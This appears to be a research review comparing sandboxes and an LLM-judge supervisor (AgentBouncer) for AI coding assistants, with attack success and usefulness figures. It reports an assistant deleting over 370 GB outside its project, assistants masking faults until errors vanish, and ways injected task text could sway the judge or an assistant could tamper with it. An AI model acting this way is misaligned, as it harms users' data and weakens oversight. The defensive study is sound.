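The assistant solved slightly more tasks under AgentBouncer than unsupervised, but the difference was about one task in 85 and could easily be chance. With so few tasks, a small loss could also go unnoticed. The 340 attack runs provide stronger evidence, because the assistant was working on real tasks there too. It solved 74.71% of them under AgentBouncer and 74.12% unsupervised. When there was no attack, AgentBouncer refused something in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result. Programs can often do without what they were refused. For example, a command that lists files shows a numeric user ID if it can't look up the owner's name.

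The supervision added 47 seconds to tasks that otherwise took about a minute. It also added $0.0036 per task in model fees, an increase of 38%. A developer waiting for a small edit would notice the delay, while someone who leaves the assistant to work alone probably wouldn't mind.

### What the version without a model shows

Joos and Pradel also ran AgentBouncer with the model switched off, so that it refused everything the 60 fixed rules didn't allow. No attack succeeded, but the assistant solved only 8.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.94% when the model was on. They present this as evidence that a fixed policy can't handle open-ended programming work.

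The comparison doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the fixed rules refused every attempt to write to the project, so the assistant couldn't edit the source code it needed to fix. The success rate reached 8.24% only because the scoring system accepts changes that the assistant writes out but doesn't apply. If only tasks in which the assistant changed the source code count, the rate is zero.

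An ordinary workspace sandbox allows writing in the project, so it would not have failed this way. Even without a model, it would also stop many of the attacks, such as those that delete system files or contact an attacker's server. Attacks that only read a sensitive file would often succeed, since the usual sandbox leaves most of the computer readable. The researchers could have tested this by adding a rule that allows writing in the project and running the tasks again without the model. None of their six comparisons is such a sandbox, so the experiment can't show how much AgentBouncer would add to the sandboxes in Codex or Claude Code.

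The model should still have an advantage when a task legitimately needs access outside the project. A workspace sandbox would refuse the change to the shell's startup file whether or not the user had asked for it. AgentBouncer can allow that change for one task and refuse it for another.

### How the judge can go wrong

Of the 340 attacks, 36 succeeded under AgentBouncer. Most of these did something that isn't clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Real attacks usually need a later step that AgentBouncer may still catch. In one test, the model allowed a script to read a configuration file by three of the four routes but blocked every attempt to send the file to an unknown server.

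Writes to the shell's startup file were a more serious weakness. The model is shown which file a program is trying to change but not the text it would add, and 5 of 20 attacks on that file succeeded. The script's second action in the routine build might therefore be allowed. Reused decisions caused two more failures. In one, the model had allowed a harmless read in a system folder and extended the permission to the whole folder, including a file that the attack later targeted.

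An attacker can also try to influence the judge through the text it receives. AgentBouncer withholds file contents and command output from the judge, but passes on the task description and the assistant's stated reasons. Anthropic withholds its assistant's explanations from the auto mode classifier to prevent this kind of influence, but AgentBouncer needs them to judge whether an access is necessary. Attacks with text in the task succeeded twice as often as the others (14.12% compared with 7.06%), though mostly when the action wasn't clearly harmful. The researchers wrote that text to persuade the assistant. An attacker who knew about the judge could also write text to persuade it, which might raise the success rate.

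The judge is also instructed to refuse access to password files, keys and credentials, and some of the attacks targeted such files. Joos and Pradel describe these instructions as general guidelines and deliberately left known targets out of the fixed rules. Still, the judge might do worse at protecting sensitive files that are less obviously secret, such as a customer spreadsheet.

The paper is a preprint from November 2026, and its code and data aren't yet public. A second run with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both assistant and judge gave a similar result, in which 7.65% of attacks succeeded, so the method doesn't depend on one company's model. But both runs used mini-swe-agent. Products such as Claude Code have more tools and their own permission systems, and may produce different requests. AgentBouncer also ran outside the container where the commands ran. On a developer's own machine, the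 user would need an extra rule to stop the assistant from tampering with AgentBouncer.

### Fixed rules with a small supervisor

A sandbox can also combine a fixed policy with decisions made while the assistant works. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a Linux sandbox, uses fixed kernel rules for everything that can be settled in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A small supervising program handles questions that depend on what the command does, such as which server it tries to contact.

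The harness that uses Sandlock can also tighten the limits during a run. For example, installing packages requires the network, but running the tests afterwards often doesn't. The harness can detect when the test program starts and then withdraw network access. The harness's developer writes this rule beforehand, so neither a user nor a model has to decide. But the fixed rules can't be loosened, so a command that unexpectedly needs another folder still fails.

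A supervisor of this kind has to prevent a program from changing a request after the check. If a program asks to connect to a permitted server, another part of it could replace the address before the kernel acts. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. It refuses any request it can't check safely.

Sandlock can also hold back file changes until the harness accepts or discards them, but it can't do the same for network traffic. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the harness accepts the whole step, but a program that needs a reply before it can continue would be stuck.

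Their evaluation is preliminary. Sandlock passed ten simple checks, such as refusing to read a forbidden file, and added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup time. They didn't test it with an assistant at work or against an attacker trying to get out.

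## How much usefulness do restrictions cost?

Restrictions can make an assistant fail at tasks and can take up its user's time, but how much depends on which limits apply. In an experiment from August 2026, the strictest limits lowered success on terminal tasks by 7 to 18 percentage points. On simple file operations, four of the five setups tested completed at least 96% of the tasks, and they differed more in how often they interrupted the user. A sandbox can also save time, since Anthropic reports 84% fewer approval prompts with one. But if limits often block ordinary work, people switch them off and lose the protection.

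### Five kinds of cost

Researchers usually judge a defence by how many attacks it stops. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), they should also measure how often it blocks harmless actions, how much delay it adds and how much work it gives the user, but the field has no agreed criteria for this. The table separates five drawbacks of restrictions.

| Cost | Example | What researchers or vendors have measured |
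|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | The task needs an upload, and the network is off | Success rates with and without limits |
| Interruptions | The assistant waits until the user approves a command | Prompts per task in one experiment, and vendors' overall figures |
| Repeated attempts | The assistant runs a blocked command again | Tool calls and model fees |
| Setup work | A developer lists the folders and hosts that a project needs | Apparently nothing, though vendors and users describe it |
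| Missing context | The assistant can't open the settings file that explains a fault | Apparently nothing separately |

How a harness enforces a restriction can change which row the loss of usefulness belongs in. If the harness blocks a command outright, the user isn't interrupted, but the task may fail. If it prompts the user instead, the task can continue after a delay.

### A comparison on 112 file tasks

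Zhong and colleagues compared five setups on 112 tasks, including Claude Code with and without YoloFS, their file system that holds back an assistant's changes. Each task was a single operation, such as reading, copying or deleting, on a file inside the project, outside it, or behind a symbolic link that led outside. They counted a user interaction each time the assistant couldn't continue without the user.

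| Setup | Success, all tasks | Success, files outside the project | Tool calls per task | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98% | 97% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 100% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 97% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 55% | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 100% | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Codex needed 1.8 calls per task, partly because it runs each command in its sandbox first. If the sandbox blocks the command, Codex asks the user and runs it again outside, so one operation takes two calls. These reruns can't explain all the extra calls, because Codex also averaged 1.4 calls per task on files inside the project, where it asked the user nothing.

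Gemini CLI succeeded on only 55% of the tasks outside the project, mainly because its built-in policy blocks access there. It often retried after being blocked, and averaged 5.7 calls on tasks with symbolic links. Its users were therefore interrupted more and got less done than users of the other four setups. Part of the gap may come from the model, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, since Gemini CLI also failed 8% of the tasks inside the project, where the other setups failed none.

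Codex and YoloFS interrupted the user equally often, but an approval in Codex lets a whole command run outside the sandbox, while an approval in YoloFS covers only one path.

The test doesn't show how well the products work for normal programming, because no task involved a build or a test suite. The researchers also told the assistants to use shell commands, so the results don't cover the built-in file tools. The tested versions date from early 2026, and auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, has since become the default in Claude Code.

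A test program approved every prompt and chose "don't ask again" where it could. A person would see more prompts if they approved one action at a time, and more failed tasks if they refused some. The interaction counts also leave out how long an assistant waits for a user who is busy with something else.

### Longer tasks under stricter limits

The main experiment that varies access and counts completed work is Boundary-Bench, which Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, describe. They took 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of jobs that an assistant does through a terminal, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Twelve combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times at each of three levels:

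- **Open:** the assistant runs as root, the Linux account with full administrator rights, and can change any file and contact any address.
- **Ordinary user:** the assistant loses root but keeps open network and file access.
- **Strict:** the assistant can't regain administrator rights, can contact only listed hosts, and can write only in a small set of folders.

At the strict level, all twelve combinations completed fewer tasks and cost more to run than at the open level. Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code had the largest drop in success rate, 18.3 percentage points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build dropped only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%.

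Results at all three levels for two of the combinations show where the losses occurred. The fees cover one attempt at each of the 89 tasks.

| | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, success | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, model fees | $13.28 | $14.25 | $15.41 |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, success | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, model fees | $46.20 | $81.59 | $123.49 |

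Removing root access caused most of Luna's loss and all of Grok's. A local assistant normally runs under the developer's own account, without administrator rights, so its starting point is closer to the second column. Compared with that column, the strict limits lowered Luna's score by 2.7 points, or 7 of 267 attempts, and Grok's score rose slightly. Differences this small could be chance. The fees still rose by 8% for Luna and 51% for Grok. The other ten combinations may have behaved differently, but the headline losses of 7 to 18 points probably overstate how much usefulness an assistant loses in a file and network sandbox on a developer's machine.

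Some of the loss was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks required something that the strict policy forbids. The benchmark's own solutions still worked for 50 of the other 82 tasks, but the researchers had to write different solutions for the remaining 32. An assistant that knows only the usual method will therefore often get stuck, even though another method exists.

Part of the loss came from the scoring. On two tasks, the original test rejected valid solutions that assistants had found under the strict policy. When Davidovich and colleagues corrected the test for one of these tasks, its success rate rose from 0% to 80.6%. Together, the two corrections add about one percentage point to the average success rate under the strict policy.

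In most of the additional failures, the assistant ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. It rarely gave up early. The researchers didn't tell the assistants about the limits, so the assistants learned of them only from error messages. Cursor's engineers saw a similar problem in their own tests, where an assistant kept retrying a blocked command without requesting more access. Haugland writes that Cursor changed its harness to name the limit that caused each failure and sometimes recommend requesting more access. He says assistants then recovered better and test results improved significantly, but he gives no numbers. Limits may therefore cause fewer failures in products that explain them than Boundary-Bench suggests.

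Boundary-Bench also ran in cloud containers with no user present. On a developer's computer, the user could have approved some of the blocked actions, which would have turned failed tasks into interruptions. Because the strict level changes network, file and administrator access together, the results don't show how much each restriction reduces usefulness.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026), a small study of one model, tested a sandbox that blocked network access. In the sandbox, 6 of 8 harmless runs succeeded in one test and 12 of 24 in another, and every run that failed had needed an upload.

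Limits that depend on the task seem to reduce usefulness less. *SkillScope* (2026) is designed to find actions in an agent's skills (saved instructions) that the task doesn't need. Deleting those actions substantially reduced success on legitimate tasks, but agents could still complete all 249 tasks when the system allowed the actions only if the current task required them. Similarly, using AgentBouncer left task success almost unchanged.

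None of these experiments changes only file access, or only network access, across a large set of ordinary programming tasks. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could measure how much each restriction reduces usefulness, although it was built to detect malicious instruction files. The method removes, one at a time, the permissions that a project's instruction file requests, and reruns the same task in the restricted sandbox. If the task still works, it didn't need that permission.

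### Ordinary work that sandboxes block

In 41 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. This group includes sandboxes that blocked legitimate commands and sandboxes that left important files exposed, and the researchers don't say how many reports belong to each kind. The following examples from the whole collection all concern blocked work:

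- **Test suites.** On macOS, Codex's sandbox blocked Vitest and Jest, two common programs for running JavaScript tests.
- **Builds.** A user's rules for permitted commands stopped working in Codex when a script started the command.
- **Graphics processors.** Codex's sandbox blocked access to the graphics processor, which machine-learning programs often need.
- **Git.** A Claude Code user had listed commands to run outside the sandbox, but the exception didn't cover the SSH program that Git starts, so uploads failed.
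- **The sandbox itself.** Codex crashed on Linux kernels without Landlock, and on some Windows machines every sandboxed command failed with an access error.

Blocking an assistant from running tests reduces its usefulness more than you would expect from the number of refused commands, because the assistant can't check its own work. The user has to run the tests and report the results, or accept untested code.

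Several of these cases were faults in the products, which vendors can fix without loosening any limits. Access to the graphics processor is a harder problem because it requires an opening in the sandbox, and someone has to decide whether the work justifies that opening. The reports date from March 2026 or earlier, so vendors have probably fixed some of the faults.

### Setup work and missing context

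Vendors and users share the work of setup. Codex's Windows sandbox, for example, needs an administrator's approval, which employees at some companies can't give themselves. Wiesen explains that part of the sandbox's slow setup runs in the background, so the user can start working before it finishes. One user in Zhong and colleagues' collection reported that setup had failed repeatedly across six versions of Codex.

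Users still have work to do after installation. A project that starts using a new package registry or a shared folder may need a new rule, and a developer who works on ten projects may need ten sets of rules. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours this takes.

Restrictions reduce usefulness in a way that is hardest to notice when they hide context the assistant needs. For example, if a program fails because of a setting in a home folder that the sandbox hides, the assistant may change the program's code until the error disappears, leaving the fault in place. The task would count as completed unless someone checked the cause. Some of the wrong solutions in Boundary-Bench may have arisen this way, but the experiment doesn't separate them from other mistakes.

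### When stricter settings protect less

A developer whose tests fail in the sandbox can look for the one rule that needs changing or turn the sandbox off, which is quicker and also unblocks every other command. At least seven of the 290 reports describe faults that pushed users to disable a sandbox or grant full access. Zhong and colleagues add that repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox also push users to do this.

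Codex users on Windows had a similar choice before OpenAI built a sandbox for them. They could approve nearly every command, including commands that only read files, or turn on Full Access, which removed approvals and restrictions. Wiesen calls both options "subpar". One user complained publicly that approving every shell command made Codex unusable. The sandbox gave them more protection than Full Access and fewer interruptions than constant approval.

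Some Windows users reported that the first sandbox failed so often that they had to grant full access anyway. Another Windows user, who was using Full Access, reported that Codex had deleted more than 370 GB of files outside the project. The report doesn't explain why the user had chosen that setting, but a working sandbox would normally have prevented the deletions.

A strict sandbox can stop fewer harmful actions overall than a looser one if enough users turn it off. Suppose the strict sandbox stops 95% of harmful actions when it is on and the looser one stops 80%. If 20% of users turn off the strict sandbox and nobody turns off the looser one, the strict one stops only 76% overall (0.95 × 80%). With these invented figures, the looser sandbox stops more once about 16% of users have turned off the strict one.

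No published survey seems to cover how often developers turn off a sandbox, or why. The closest is a survey in which Notion, Amplify and Vercel (2026) asked respondents what their agents may do. Among respondents using agents, 10% gave them read-only access, 65% let them write with a person involved, and 25% gave them full autonomy. A fully autonomous agent may still be restricted, because it can work without approvals inside a locked container.

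According to Anthropic, one in four Claude Code sessions starts with permission checks bypassed. This offers a little more evidence of how much restrictions reduce usefulness, but it doesn't show how many of those users had first tried a stricter setting, and some of them may have been working in a container.

Vendors can reduce the temptation to grant full access by offering intermediate settings. Users in the collected reports asked for approvals that last a limited time or cover one task, and for a setting between Codex's restrictive default and full access. For example, a narrow exception for a test program would leave the rest of the sandbox in place.

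### How a sandbox can reduce interruptions

With a sandbox, a harness can run most commands without asking the user for permission, and ask only when a command needs something outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Cursor reported in February 2026 that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

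Anthropic and Cursor measured these figures themselves and published no method. Neither company gives the number of sessions, describes the tasks or says whether the same people worked with and without the sandbox. If people with simpler projects were more likely to use the sandbox, they would have had fewer prompts even without it. Anthropic counted prompts and Cursor counted stops, so the figures also don't show that Claude Code's sandbox works better than Cursor's.

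The 112-task comparison gives some independent support. Codex, whose sandbox is on by default, interrupted users less than half as often as Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default. The two products differ in other ways, so the sandbox may not account for the whole gap.

If an assistant takes 100 actions and the user has to approve each one, the 84% reduction in prompts would leave 16. Neither vendor reports how long users spend on a prompt, so the times in the first column are assumptions.

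| Assumed time per prompt | 100 prompts | 16 prompts | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 5 minutes | 48 seconds | 4 minutes 12 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 42 minutes |

If each prompt took 10 seconds, a developer who spent half an hour setting up the sandbox would recover that time during the third such session. But a single task that failed because of the sandbox and took the developer 14 minutes to finish by hand would cancel a whole session's saving.

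The developer could also use the time to read more carefully. Spreading the original 16 minutes 40 seconds over 16 prompts leaves just over a minute for each. More careful reading could matter because users approve about 93% of prompts and most testers missed an obviously dangerous one. Nobody has shown that people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts.

The calculation assumes that every action causes a prompt, but Claude Code has always let some simple commands run without asking. In auto mode, users already see few prompts, so a sandbox now saves them less time than the 84% figure suggests.

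### What Cowork's virtual machine cost

Anthropic gave up some isolation when it moved Cowork's harness out of the virtual machine, so that the assistant would still respond if the virtual machine failed to start. One user in Zhong and colleagues' collection had reported such a failure on Windows. Anthropic doesn't say how often these failures happened, so it is hard to judge how much reliability it gained in exchange for the lost isolation.

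Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside the virtual machine. Updates to the virtual machine could break programs the servers depended on, and companies found the servers harder to audit inside it. Some servers could never have worked there because they need another program on the computer, such as a database.

Administrators now have to decide which of these servers to allow, taking on some of the work the virtual machine used to do.
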